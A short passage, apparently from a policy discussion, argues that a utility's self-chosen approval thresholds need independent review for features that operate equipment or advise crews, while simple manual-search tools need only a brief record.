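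Under such a rule, a utility could choose a threshold so lax that any product would pass. An independent reviewer would therefore have to check the thresholds, at least for features that can operate equipment or whose advice could endanger a crew. For a tool that only searches manuals, a short record without outside review should be enough, because a slow approval could do more harm than the errors it prevents.
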